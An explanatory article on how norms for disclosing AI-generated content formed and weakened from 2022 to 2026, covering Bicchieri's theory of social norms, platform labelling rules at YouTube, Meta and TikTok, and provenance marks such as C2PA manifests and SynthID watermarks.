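# How norms for disclosing AI-generated content formed and weakened, 2022–2026

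## What disclosure means and what makes it a norm

AI disclosure is the practice of telling an audience that artificial intelligence made or altered what they are seeing, hearing or reading. It applies to AI-generated content, meaning text, images, audio or video that a generative model produced wholly or mainly, and more broadly to synthetic media, meaning any image, recording or video that AI generated or altered, whether or not it deceives anyone. Tools that make such material cheaply and convincingly reached the public in 2022. Since then, social media platforms, technology companies, political campaigns and governments have declared that people should know when AI made what they see. Some of these declarations have become law. Others are voluntary, and some leaders and campaigns have published synthetic media without disclosing how they made it.

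### Disclosure and its neighbours

The most familiar form of disclosure is the label, which a viewer can see or hear. *AI disclosure label* (Rijo, 2026) describes it for advertisers as a visible notice that AI generated or materially altered an ad or a post. Provenance data is machine-readable information, attached to a file or hidden in it, about where the file came from. A watermark is a signal inside the picture or sound that software can detect. Neither reaches a viewer unless the site or app displaying the file shows it.

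A disclosure is also only as reliable as the person or mechanism behind it. *AI Content Disclosure for HTML*, a draft proposal from the W3C AI Content Disclosure Community Group, would let authors declare how much AI was involved in a web page or in one element of it. A news site could then mark a machine-written summary differently from the human-written investigation beside it, but readers would have to trust the author's declaration. The draft contrasts this with the signed provenance claims of C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which tie a statement about origin to the file.

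Disclosure is easy to confuse with detection and authentication. In detection, the sender says nothing and somebody else finds out that AI was used. Getty Images, a large supplier of stock photographs, relied on detection when it banned AI images in 2022. Its chief executive, Craig Peters, said the company would depend on users to identify and report them, according to Hyperallergic's *Citing Copyright Concerns, Getty Images Bans AI-Generated Content*. Authentication proves that a file is real. A news agency could authenticate every photograph it publishes without telling readers anything about the synthetic images circulating elsewhere, and many genuine photographs carry no proof.

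Disclosure is separate from consent, which concerns the person in the picture. An advertiser who uses a synthetic double of an actor with the actor's agreement but no label has consent without disclosure. Someone who posts a fake nude of a classmate without consent can label it as AI, but the label hardly helps the classmate. A label tells people how something was made, but not whether it should have been made. One creator quoted in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on crediting AI-generated content in social media feeds, thought nobody should push fake images of war on the public, labelled or unlabelled.

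### Bicchieri's three conditions

In everyday speech a norm can be almost any regular behaviour. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri uses the word more strictly. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, defines a social norm by two beliefs and a preference that depends on them. For disclosure they come out like this:

1. Empirical expectations: the sender believes that enough of the relevant group discloses.
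2. Normative expectations: she believes that enough of the group thinks she ought to disclose, and may punish her if she does not.
3. Conditional preference: she prefers to disclose on condition that she holds both of these beliefs.

The conditional preference matters most. If the sender's beliefs about other people change, her conduct changes too, even if her own opinion of honesty does not. Bicchieri also predicts that when a person's private view conflicts with what she thinks others expect, she will usually do what she thinks they expect.

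*The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of Bicchieri's 2006 book *The Grammar of Society*, gives a more exact version. Take a population P and a rule R for situations of type S. The conditional followers, P_cf, are the members of P who know that R applies in S and would prefer to obey it if their expectations held. The followers, P_f, are the conditional followers whose expectations do hold, so P_f ⊆ P_cf ⊆ P. R is a social norm when P_cf is large enough, and people follow the norm when P_f is large enough as well. A norm can therefore exist while hardly anyone obeys it, because the conditional followers may be waiting for others to go first. "Large enough" has no fixed value, since each person has her own threshold and complies only if she believes the group has passed it. Sanctions matter to some people, while others comply simply because they think the expectation is legitimate.

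Expectations carry so much weight because most senders have some reason to keep quiet. Suppose everyone who posts AI images would like labels to be reliable, but each would gain by leaving off her own, since viewers who are used to labels will take an unlabelled picture for a photograph. This has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. Bicchieri argues that a norm, once people accept it, changes how they rank the outcomes. Applied to disclosure, her rankings for a single sender look like this:

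| | Others disclose | Others stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| No norm: she discloses | second best | worst |
| No norm: she stays silent | best | third |
| Norm in place: she discloses | best | worst |
| Norm in place: she stays silent | third | second best |

Without a norm, a person does better by staying silent, whatever the others do. With one, the best choice is to do what the others are doing, so universal disclosure and universal silence are both stable. Bicchieri acknowledges that the model cannot represent time, and she thinks building a norm feels quite different from abandoning one. An early adopter of a new rule may enjoy being among the first, while the last person to keep an old one makes a sacrifice and gets no credit.

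### Habits, platform rules, pledges and laws

Bicchieri's stock example of a habit is brushing one's teeth, which people do whether or not they expect others to. A designer who credits Midjourney under every picture because she likes crediting her tools has a habit of disclosure, and she would continue if everyone else stopped. Moral rules are also unconditional. In Bicchieri's example, someone can reasonably defend not paying club dues by saying that nobody else does, but that would not excuse an atrocity. People who think unlabelled fakes are lies treat disclosure as a moral rule, so what others do should not affect them much.

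Platform rules are explicit, and one company writes and enforces them. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) sorts such rules into two approaches. Academic publishers such as Springer Nature require authors to document their use of AI, while the blogging site Medium encourages disclosure by restricting the distribution and earnings of undisclosed AI-generated writing. Either approach can lead writers to label their work without creating a norm, if they comply only to get published or reach readers. According to the paper, many writers also do not know when they are expected to disclose AI use or what disclosure should look like. Without that knowledge, the most basic condition in Bicchieri's 2006 account is not met. She calls this condition contingency, and it requires people to know that the rule exists and which situations it covers.

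A pledge is a public promise with no legal penalty for breaking it. Pledges can help establish a norm because people who would gladly change their behaviour still need some assurance that others will too, and Bicchieri lists common pledges among the methods that have worked to provide it. Laws come from the state, specify whom they bind and carry formal penalties, but they can exist for years without a corresponding norm. *The Rules We Live By* describes a society where the law forbids bribery and many individuals privately condemn it, yet officials still take bribes and everyone tolerates it.

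### What people do and what they approve of

Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, called what most people do the descriptive norm and what most people approve of the injunctive norm. These correspond roughly to Bicchieri's empirical and normative expectations. The psychologists' field experiments on littering showed that the two norms can diverge. In one, 139 hospital visitors returned to their cars in a parking garage and found a handbill under the windscreen wiper, with no bin nearby. The researchers had either cleaned the garage or strewn it with rubbish. Disapproval of littering was presumably the same in both conditions, yet 41% of people dropped the handbill in the dirty garage and 11% in the clean one.

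The experimenters also had an accomplice drop a handbill in front of half the visitors. Littering rose from 32% to 54% in the dirty garage and fell from 14% to 6% in the clean one, perhaps because seeing one person litter drew attention to how tidy the place was. The fall was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, with 358 visitors to an amusement park, 18% littered on a spotless path, 10% on a path with a single handbill and about 40% on the most littered paths. The drop from 18% to 10% was not significant either. FORRT's *Social Norms*, a teaching text, describes a 2021 replication in which even one piece of litter could lead people to break the rule. The finding that people litter more in dirty surroundings is well supported, but it is much less certain that a single conspicuous violation strengthens a norm.

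The comparison with AI images has an important limit. Anyone can see litter, but a good synthetic photograph without a label looks like an ordinary photograph, so a feed full of violations can seem to have none. Bicchieri suspects that norms about private behaviour last longer than others because violations are hidden, and that they may collapse quickly once people learn how many were breaking them. Better detection might therefore damage a disclosure norm by exposing how few people follow it.

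What people do also differs from what they approve of in everyday cases. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), one respondent admitted, "I don't tend to tell people I use AI for my emails", and another, who was not ashamed of the work, still expected a stigma. Some would tell colleagues but not clients. Bicchieri calls the people whose reactions matter the reference network. A review of her 2016 book, *Norms in the Wild*, gives the example of mothers-in-law whose disapproval determines whether a young woman breastfeeds. A campaign's reference network may be its donors and supporters, who care more about winning than about labels.

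### Signs that a norm is forming or weakening

On these definitions, three kinds of evidence would show a disclosure norm forming: people state the expectation openly in codes, rules or public criticism; senders disclose, including where nobody forces them to; and others criticise those who don't, specifically for failing to disclose. An outcry over a fake video does not necessarily count as the third kind, because it is usually about the lie the video tells, and people would have objected to the same lie made with actors and a camera.

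If a disclosure norm weakened, compliance would fall, violators would face no consequences, and they would stop making excuses. Someone who makes an excuse ("a junior staffer posted it", "everyone could see it was a joke") concedes that the rule applied. A violator who shrugs or mocks the question does not expect anyone important to enforce the rule. People who say "everybody does it" fall in between, because they still recognise the rule but no longer believe that others follow it.

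The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes how a norm can collapse. In a strictly honest community, a single newcomer who cheats meets hostility and perhaps exclusion. If a large group of thieves moves in, the residents stop expecting honesty and see no reason to be honest themselves, so the norm dies even if no one decides that theft is acceptable. This account fits AI disclosure only if most senders once followed the rule, because compliance can't fall from a level it never reached.

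### Five test files

A norm applies to a type of situation, and for AI that type is badly defined. *Unspectacular Feed* cites a finding that only 9 of 40 platforms explicitly defined AI-generated content or a related concept. It raises the question of whether the threshold for disclosure should depend on the tool, on how much of the work it automated, or on what changed in the depicted scene. These criteria give different results for five files.

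1. A real photograph from which someone has removed one object with AI. The automation is slight and nearly all of the picture is what the camera recorded, but if the object was a weapon or a bystander, the edit changes what the photograph is evidence of. Getty's 2022 ban exempted editing tools such as Photoshop, so a test based on the tool can miss this file.
2. A cartoon of a politician as a toddler. A model drew every line of it, and no sane viewer takes it for a record of anything.
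3. A photorealistic video of a candidate giving a speech the candidate never gave. This is a deepfake, meaning synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing what they did not say or do. All three thresholds catch it, so if it circulates unlabelled the definition is not to blame.
4. AI stock footage of a handshake. It is realistic and wholly synthetic, but it depicts no actual person or event, and a viewer who believes that two strangers once shook hands has come to little harm.
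5. A press release that a chatbot drafted. There is no scene to alter, and a press officer may have rewritten half of it before it went out. The W3C group's draft points out that EU law excuses some AI-written text from disclosure if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

### From bans to labels, 2022–2026

The earliest rules banned AI material outright. Gizmodo's *Getty Says No to AI-Generated Images* (2022) reported that in September 2022 Getty Images stopped accepting AI-generated images and said it would remove those it already held, because of open questions about copyright. The art sites Newgrounds and Fur Affinity took similar measures, and the photography site PurplePort banned machine-made images for containing too little human input. That December, days after ChatGPT appeared, the programmers' forum Stack Overflow temporarily barred answers written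 with it, as Tech Newsday's *Stack Overflow temporarily suspend responses from OpenAI’s ChatGPT chatbot* (2022) reported on 6 December. Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers* quotes moderators complaining that too few of the answers were correct, and The Decoder's *Stack Overflow bans ChatGPT posts for incorrect content* adds that there were thousands of them, more than the site could check. None of these sites said that audiences had a right to know, and because they banned AI content they had none to label. Getty still launched its own AI image generator in September 2023, as O'Brien (2023) reported in *Getty Images’ up to $1.8 trillion lawsuit about AI plagiarism*. Between 2023 and 2025 large platforms wrote labelling rules, technology companies and some campaigns signed pledges, and legislators passed the first disclosure laws. The EU's duty to label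 authentic-looking synthetic content took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*. Rijo found that by November 2026 labels were compulsory on some advertisements in the EU, India, China and New York. On 2 December, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Facebook expands AI disclosures* that Facebook was changing its rules to limit the reach of unlabelled AI-generated posts.

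## Platform rules on which content must be labelled

Social media platforms have three ways to find out that a post contains AI-generated content. The uploader can declare it, usually with a switch on the upload screen. The platform's software can read provenance data in the file. The platform can also run a detector, which estimates from the picture or sound itself whether a generative model made it. YouTube, TikTok and Meta (the owner of Facebook, Instagram and Threads) all make the uploader responsible for declaring realistic AI video, but they differ in how far they use the other two methods to catch undeclared AI content.

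### How the rules developed, 2023–2024

TikTok required creators to disclose realistic synthetic scenes before it offered a label for them. *Integrity and Authenticity* (2023), a chapter of its community guidelines dated that March, required a sticker or caption and suggested wordings that included "fake" and "not real". In August TikTok added a switch for declaring AI content to the upload screen, with a warning that it might take down undeclared videos. Tubefilter (2023) remarked that TikTok had not been clear about what counted as a "realistic scene". TikTok officially launched the creator label on 19 September, according to Rijo. By then its tone had changed, and MediaPost's *TikTok Provides Creators With New Labels For AI-Generated Content* quotes the company suggesting that creators could use the label to "showcase the innovations" in their work. This asks less of creators than calling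 their own videos fake, which few people want to do.

Rules for political advertising came next. On 6 September 2023 Google announced that election advertisers would have to disclose synthetic content depicting real people or events, a rule that Rijo says took effect that November. Meta explains on its help page for ads that advertisers must also disclose AI-made or AI-edited images, video and audio in ads about social issues, elections or politics. TikTok needed no such rule because it does not accept paid political advertising.

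Unpaid posts were harder to handle, and a crudely edited video of President Biden forced Meta to rethink its approach. The original footage, from October 2022, showed Biden exchanging "I Voted" stickers with his adult granddaughter. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a version that looped one moment so that he seemed to be touching her chest, with a caption calling him a "pedophile". In *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024), published on 5 February, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, let the post stay up. Meta's manipulated media policy covered only AI-made video that showed people saying things they had not said, and this clip was not made with AI and did not change Biden's words.

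The Board upheld the decision but called the policy behind it "incoherent, lacking in persuasive justification" (quoted in Axios' *Oversight board urges Meta to revise its policy on manipulated media*, 2024). Its main complaint, according to Atlanta Black Star's *Meta’s Oversight Board Blasts Facebook Policy Allowing Altered Clip of Biden* (2024), was that Meta had focused on how people made a video and neglected the harms it wanted to prevent. The Board proposed that Meta stop removing manipulated media that broke no other rule and instead label it as significantly altered and possibly misleading. Meta agreed to that and to two further changes, described in the Oversight Board's *Meta Makes Significant Changes to Manipulated Media Policy*. The policy would cover audio as well as video, and depictions of things people had not done as well as things they had not said, whatever the method of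 alteration.

In March 2024, YouTube introduced its own system for creators to declare altered or synthetic content. According to *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content*, most labels would appear in the expanded description, which viewers have to click to open. Videos on sensitive subjects such as health, news, elections and finance would get a more prominent label on the video itself. Penalties would follow once creators had had time to adjust.

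In May 2024, Meta began applying a "Made with AI" label when an uploader declared AI use or when its systems found standard AI signals in an image file. The label soon appeared on genuine photographs that their owners had retouched with tools like Adobe's Generative Fill, because editing programs write such signals into a file even when AI has done very little. Photographers objected, and according to Rijo, Meta changed the wording to "AI info" on 1 July. Meta's case study for the non-profit Partnership on AI, *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, acknowledges that minor edits were triggering the label and that this surprised creators.

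The new wording was vaguer, and viewers still could not tell from it whether AI had been used to retouch a sky or generate a whole scene. Meta now shows "AI info" on an unpaid post when the file's signals indicate that AI created the content. If they indicate only that AI modified it, Meta puts the information in the post's options menu.

### The position in 2026

YouTube has changed its system most in the past year. As YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* explained in May 2026, the label for photorealistic AI content has moved from the description to directly below the player, or onto the picture itself in Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos. YouTube now also adds the label itself when its detector finds significant photorealistic AI content in a video and the creator has not said whether the video uses AI. The earlier system was formally compulsory, though YouTube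 had launched it without penalties and The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* called it voluntary.

Creators can switch off most of YouTube's automatic labels. The help page *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, as of October 2026, lists three exceptions: content made with YouTube's own AI tools, content carrying C2PA metadata, and content that a human reviewer has labelled. This lets creators remove mistaken labels, but it also lets dishonest creators remove correct ones, at least until a reviewer looks at the video.

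TikTok uses all three methods as well. In May 2024 it began reading C2PA data and warned that the number of automatic labels would grow slowly, because the method works only on files that carry the data (TikTok, 2024). The company later added its own detection models, and it has tested an invisible watermark that only TikTok can read, for content that loses its label when someone edits or re-uploads it. In November 2025 TikTok's *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025) put the number of labelled videos at 1.3 billion. By July 2026 the figure had passed 3 billion (C2PA, 2026).

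Meta has also published counts. Its *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that in 29 days of October 2024 people saw the "AI info" label on more than 360 million pieces of Facebook content and more than 330 million on Instagram. These totals show that labels are common on both companies' platforms, but not whether most AI content is labelled, because neither company gives the number of AI-generated posts that went unlabelled. Independent tests of that rate are discussed with provenance data.

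For unpaid posts, Meta requires uploaders to declare AI-generated photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio, but not still images. According to the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), Meta could apply its "AI info" label automatically only to still images, and relied on declarations for video and audio. An AI video therefore goes unlabelled if its uploader doesn't declare it, unless Meta's staff step in. An AI image without metadata can also go unlabelled without anyone breaking the declaration rule.

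The stated penalties are mostly loose:

- YouTube reserves penalties for creators who "consistently" fail to disclose. They risk having videos removed or losing their place in the Partner Programme, through which creators earn money. Disclosure itself, YouTube adds, neither limits a video's audience nor affects its eligibility to earn.
- On TikTok, unlabelled content may face removal, restriction or a label that TikTok applies itself, depending on the harm it could cause.
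- Meta's help page mentions only that "there may be penalties". The Oversight Board asked the company to publish what they are and when they apply. Facebook's December 2026 plan to limit the reach of unlabelled AI posts is more definite.

In its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing that reproduces its community guidelines, TikTok warns that repeated failure to declare paid content can lead to a temporary posting restriction or a ban. The section on AI sets out no similar penalties for repeat offenders, so creators have much less idea of the penalty for hiding their use of AI than for hiding a sponsor.

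### Advertising

Ad rules make advertisers responsible for labelling. Advertisers have accounts and contracts with platforms, and their ads go through approval queues, so platforms can refuse an ad before anyone sees it. TikTok's *Misleading and false content* (2025) requires advertisers to apply TikTok's AI label or their own clear notice to fully AI-generated or significantly modified material. TikTok rejects or restricts ads in which it finds undisclosed AI content.

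Google extended disclosure beyond elections. From February 2024, sellers on its Merchant Center had to keep a metadata tag on AI-generated product images. In July 2026, it added a setting in Google Ads and four related products where the advertiser or agency states whether an ad contains AI material. Rijo notes that in two of Google's programming interfaces, the answer can't be reset to blank once given. Osmundson (2026), in *Google Ads Requires Disclosure For AI-Generated Content*, describes the change as a requirement covering third-party creative, meaning material not made with Google's tools. Google automatically flags the output of its own tools.

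Viewers have to look for much of this information. Google puts it in a panel called "How this ad was made", inside the ad's menu. Meta (2025) labels ads made with its own generative tools, and places the label beside the word "Sponsored" if the ad includes an AI-generated photorealistic person. Otherwise the label is generally in the three-dot menu, as are labels on ads made with other companies' AI tools. Meta's October 2024 figures suggest that few people open AI labels. Facebook displayed "AI info" on unpaid posts more than 380 billion times, and users clicked it or took some other action about 26 million times, or roughly once in 15,000 displays. People can read a visible label without clicking it, but they have to open a menu to read a label inside it.

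### Five files under three sets of rules

The table applies the 2026 rules for unpaid posts to the five test files from the previous section. The TikTok column follows the guidelines in TikTok's April filing. ConductAtlas' *AI-Generated Content Labeling Requirement*, a record of changes to platform terms, indicates that TikTok kept the basic requirement in the 24 September edition.

| File | YouTube | Meta | TikTok |
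|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph, one object removed with AI | If used in a video, declaration required when the edit could mislead about what happened | No declaration required; a note in the menu if the file carries an AI-editing signal | Label required if the removal is misleading |
| Cartoon of a politician as a toddler | Exempt as unrealistic | No declaration required; "AI info" possible if the file carries an AI signal | Exempt as an artistic style |
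| Photorealistic video of a speech the candidate never gave | Declaration required; label below the player | Declaration required; staff may add a stronger warning | Banned even with a label if it gives the candidate political positions never taken |
| AI stock footage of a handshake | Declaration required | Declaration required | Label required |
| Press release drafted by a chatbot | Outside the rule | Outside the rule | Outside the rule |

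The platforms disagree most sharply over deepfakes of political candidates. Labelling rules at YouTube and Meta require disclosure, while TikTok bans these videos even when they are labelled. TikTok also bans invented endorsements, fake crisis events and content made to look like it came from a real news source.

Meta's system can also label a harmless cartoon and miss a doctored photograph. The cartoon gets an "AI info" label if the program that drew it left a signal in the file. Users do not have to declare a photograph edited to remove a weapon or a witness, and Meta puts any note about the edit in a menu. Meta's software sorts files by the signals they contain, which are a poor guide to whether an image could deceive someone.

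The sixth test is the looped Biden clip, which involved no AI. TikTok's rule covers it, because the company counts rearranged clips and changes of speed as significant edits whatever the tool. Meta's declaration rule also covers it, since it applies to realistic video that someone has altered digitally. YouTube's rule would once have covered it too. In April 2026, its help page *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content* applied to meaningful alteration with any editing tool, and one of its examples was doctored audio that made a popular singer seem to miss a note. By October the page had a new title, asked creators to disclose what they had generated or altered with AI, and no longer included the singer example. YouTube's general rules on harmful content still apply to a crude edit, but its disclosure rule is now limited to AI, a restriction the Oversight Board criticised at Meta in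 2024.

Platforms also have different rules for AI voices. Meta requires a label on a reel with a realistic AI voiceover. TikTok exempts generic text-to-speech narration unless the voice belongs to a recognisable person. YouTube exempts creators who clone their own voice for narration or dubbing. A creator who narrates a video with a clone of her own voice must therefore label it on Meta but not on YouTube. On TikTok, the requirement probably depends on whether she is well known enough for people to recognise her.

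### Why "realistic" and "altered" are hard to apply

"Realistic" can describe how a scene looks or whether it could have happened. A lifelike video of a unicorn is realistic only in the first sense. YouTube exempts a video of a person riding a unicorn through a fantastical world, so its test leans towards plausibility. Meta's rule refers to photorealistic video, and its example of an exempt video is a landscape drawn like a cartoon, which suggests that Meta would require a label on the lifelike unicorn.

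TikTok has changed its definition of a realistic scene more than once. In 2023 the term meant fake people, places or events "that look like they are real". In April 2024, TikTok (2024) defined a scene as realistic if it would lead someone to think that the person was real or the event had happened. The guidelines in the 2026 filing went back to judging scenes by appearance, with content that "looks like it could be real".

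All of these definitions depend on how viewers perceive the content, and viewers differ. An uploader deciding whether a video is realistic has to guess about an audience in which some people will recognise it as AI-generated and others may not. In June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page presenting itself as a news source posted a video of ruined buildings, supposedly in the Israeli city of Haifa. It drew more than 700,000 views. Several people commented that it was AI-generated, but the user who later took the case to the Oversight Board complained about "terrorism acts" and gave no clear sign of knowing the footage was fake.

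The second threshold is worded differently across platforms. YouTube's rules refer to content that a creator has "meaningfully" altered, while TikTok and Meta's ad rules refer to "significant" edits. YouTube explains the distinction best, treating an edit as minor if it is mainly aesthetic and could not mislead a viewer about what actually happened. This is sensible, but it requires creators to judge what a picture is evidence of, which they cannot do by listing the tools used or counting the changed pixels. For example, YouTube lets creators use AI without disclosure to extend a backdrop so that a car seems to move, but requires disclosure of AI footage of a surfer in Maui in a travel promotion, presumably because viewers of the promotion are deciding whether to go there.

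Companies differ on whether the same kind of edit needs a label. Meta's ad rules give background generation as an example of a significant edit. TikTok's ad rules class removing or modifying a background as minor, but its rules for ordinary posts require a label when someone adds or removes a background in a misleading way. Partnership on AI's *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content*, a summary of TikTok's submission to the non-profit, lists deciding where to draw the line among the difficulties the company faced. Three years of revisions haven't removed that difficulty. A creator can follow the rules carefully and still not know whether a particular edit counts. Bicchieri thinks a norm requires people to know when a rule applies, and this uncertainty weakens that knowledge.

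### Labelling the process or the harm

Much of this confusion comes from using one label both to record that AI made or altered something (a process label) and to warn that content may mislead, however it was made (a harm label). Meta uses "AI info" as a process label and has two stronger warnings, "High Risk" and "High Risk AI", for digitally created or altered content that carries a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter. "High Risk AI" applies when there are reliable signs that the maker used AI.

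Process labels are far easier to apply. Uploaders know whether they used a generator, and software can often detect it from the file, so a company can label billions of posts without judging whether any of them is true. The company also stays out of political disputes, because a government's AI video gets the same label as its opponents'. But the labels give most viewers little of the information they care about. An AI-generated stock image of a handshake and a fabricated speech both get "AI info", while a misleading clip looped in ordinary editing software may get no label. Photographers had a fair complaint in 2024 about the "Made with AI" label, which described how a picture was made but which audiences could easily take to mean that the picture was fake.

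Labels based on potential harm put warnings on the most dangerous content, and the Oversight Board favoured them in the Biden case. But they depend on someone assessing the content quickly, which didn't happen with the Haifa video. Six users reported it a total of nine times, but Meta's automated systems did not send it for human review. A classifier sent it to outside fact-checkers, who never reviewed it. Only Meta's in-house policy teams can apply the two high-risk labels, and they examined the post only after the Board had chosen the case, when they thought it was too late for a label to be relevant. The Board ruled that the video should have had the "High Risk AI" label. One case can't show how often this happens, but any video would face the same bottleneck, because a small group of staff has to review each one before adding a warning.

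The Board wants Meta to attach provenance data to everything its own AI tools produce, invest in better detectors for video and audio, and create faster routes from automated systems to the high-risk labels. Some members thought a warning alone was too weak and wanted Meta to stop recommending such posts or show them to fewer people. TikTok already excludes realistic content on matters of public importance from its main recommendation feed if it could mislead people and TikTok has not yet confirmed whether it is AI-generated or significantly edited. This gives TikTok time to decide, but it will also hold back some genuine footage during a crisis, when people most want to see it.

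Platforms can also use either kind of label as a substitute for removal. A critique from Loyola University Chicago argues that Meta shifted responsibility for judging manipulated media onto users in July 2024, when it moved such media from the list of misinformation it removes to the list of content it labels. The objection is strongest against process labels, which leave nearly all the judging to the viewer. It applies less to the Board's proposal, which kept removal for content that breaks another rule and would have told viewers directly that a video might mislead them.

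Until May 2026, the prominence of YouTube's label depended partly on a video's subject, so a synthetic video about an election, a war or a disease got a more prominent label than one about a holiday. YouTube now gives the prominent label to photorealistic videos that AI has generated or meaningfully altered, whatever their subject. The new rule is simpler to follow and to automate, and the label is easier to see on ordinary videos. But the label no longer distinguishes a fake hospital scene from a less serious fake, such as a beach.

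For a disclosure norm, the important difference between process labels and harm labels is who can apply them. Creators can reasonably admit to having used AI, and may even be proud of it, but hardly anyone will label their own work as misleading, least of all those most willing to deceive. Harm labels therefore have to come from a platform or an outside checker, while creators can learn to expect one another to disclose their use of AI.

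## How files are marked at the source, and how often platforms show the mark

Creators who want to deceive people will not declare that they used AI, and many honest ones forget. A platform can still label their posts if the program that made the file left a mark in it. AI companies use three kinds of mark: a signed record attached to the file, a plain metadata field, and a watermark hidden in the picture or sound. The generator adds them automatically, and by May 2026 Google alone had watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos. But when a journalist uploaded AI-generated files to five large platforms in March 2026, the best two labelled about two-thirds of them and the worst labelled one in seven.

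### Inside a C2PA manifest

C2PA's signed record is called a manifest, or a Content Credential when the coalition addresses the public. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, gives a manifest three parts: a set of statements about the file, called assertions; a claim that ties the assertions together; and a signature on the claim. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), a guide for software developers, works through the case of a newly generated picture. If the picture were the AI stock image of a handshake from the five test files, the generator would go through these steps:

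1. Write the assertions. One compulsory assertion describes what happened to the file. Here it contains the action "created", the date and time, the name and version of the generator, and a source type from a standard list. For a picture that a model made from scratch, the source type is "trainedAlgorithmicMedia". Optional assertions can name the model or record the prompt.
2. Bind the record to the picture. The generator runs the picture's data m through a cryptographic hash function H, which turns data of any length into a short string, h = H(m). Changing one pixel produces a different string, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second picture with the same one. The generator stores h as the other compulsory assertion, the hard binding.
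3. Assemble the claim c, which lists the assertions with a hash of each, and sign it. The signature s = Sign(k, c) uses a private key k that belongs to the company responsible for the generator.
4. Add the company's certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that the matching public key belongs to that company. Web browsers rely on the same kind of certificate to check who runs a website.
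5. Embed the manifest in the file or store it elsewhere. A trusted time-stamp, if the generator adds one, keeps the signature valid after the certificate expires.

To check the image, a validator (any program that verifies manifests) recomputes the hash and compares it with h. It then uses the public key to verify the signature, and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of authorities that C2PA maintains. The hashes differ if someone has repainted the hands. If someone has changed the source type to pass the picture off as a photograph, the altered assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim, and a new claim would need a new signature.

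Editing a file adds to its record. The first test file is a real photograph from which someone removed one object with AI. The editing program would open a new manifest that refers to the original photograph as its parent. It would then record the AI edit with a source type meaning that a model had augmented or corrected an existing picture, and it could also record which region changed. A platform that used all of this could tell viewers that AI had removed something from the lower left corner of a real photograph. Meta's "Made with AI" label of 2024 made no such distinction.

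### What a viewer can conclude

If the checks succeed, a viewer knows who signed the statements about the file and that nobody has altered the protected data since. C2PA (2025) acknowledges that its credentials establish that the provenance data is well formed and intact, and that the signer's certificate traces back to the trust list, but not whether the data is true. The viewer still has to decide whether to believe the signer. For example, a camera can sign a photograph of a staged protest, and the manifest will be valid because the camera did take the picture.

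The record may also be incomplete, and verification cannot reveal events that nobody recorded, according to *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review of evidence about media files. Some entries rely solely on the signer's statement. For instance, when an editing program inserts a picture that has no manifest, C2PA's guide lets the signer declare that the picture was AI-generated.

Critics think C2PA's supporters have oversold even the technical guarantee. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) argues that the specification promises only that validators can detect tampering with the credentials and changes to certain parts of the file. The second promise does not apply to the "exclusion range", a part of the file that the hash skips. In its own 2025 explanation, C2PA says the hard binding ensures that any change to the file will invalidate the manifest. The critics have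 the stronger case here, because the May 2025 version of the specification allows the hash to skip sections of ordinary metadata. The hash still protects the picture, which matters more to most viewers than its caption field, but a reader who sees a valid credential may assume that it also covers a date or caption stored elsewhere in the file.

A file without a manifest could be a real photograph from an ordinary camera, an AI image from a program that adds no manifest, or an AI image whose manifest was lost before it reached the viewer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the C2PA standard as useful evidence when a manifest is present and recommends combining it with other safeguards. Manifests can be missing because C2PA built an opt-in system for people who want to show where their work came from. Its specification strongly encourages software makers to let creators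 control which provenance data they include. That suits a news photographer, but someone who hopes to pass off a fake can decline to opt in.

### The IPTC field and SynthID

The second, much simpler kind of mark is a metadata field called Digital Source Type. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, maintains the field, and C2PA borrowed its list of source types from it. An AI company can skip the manifest and write "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" in a picture's ordinary metadata, beside the caption and the photographer's name. Meta's image generator does this. IPTC reported that Google has also used the field, along with a credit line that reads "Made with Google AI". The field is easy to write and read, but it has no signature, so nobody can tell from it who made the entry or whether someone changed it later.

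Watermarks are built into the content. Google DeepMind announced SynthID on 29 August 2023, according to PPC Land's *Explaining SynthID*, and later extended it from images to video, audio and text. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the image version. After a generator finishes a picture, a neural network called an encoder makes changes to it that people cannot see. A second network, the decoder, looks for the resulting pattern without needing the original picture. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use it with any generator, including those of other companies.

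The designers had to balance preserving the picture's quality, making the watermark survive everyday changes such as compression, and hiding extra information in it. Improving one tends to worsen the others. For example, a strong visible pattern would survive almost anything, but companies don't want one covering their best pictures.

Detecting a watermark is also a statistical judgement, whereas a manifest's hash either matches or does not. Gowal and colleagues compared watermarking systems with every detector set to raise a false alarm on 0.1% of unmarked pictures. At that setting, a platform that scanned a million real photographs would wrongly flag about 1,000. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more genuine watermarks. Platforms have to choose between these errors, probably with the photographers' complaints of 2024 in mind.

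| | C2PA manifest | IPTC field | SynthID watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Attached to the file or stored separately | Ordinary photo metadata | The picture or sound itself |
| Information | Software, time, edits, source files, signer | Source type | Use of a participating company's AI tools, with room for a short code |
| Protection against false entries | Signature and certificate | None | Difficulty of imitating the pattern |
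| After ordinary processing | Often lost | Often lost | Usually still detectable |

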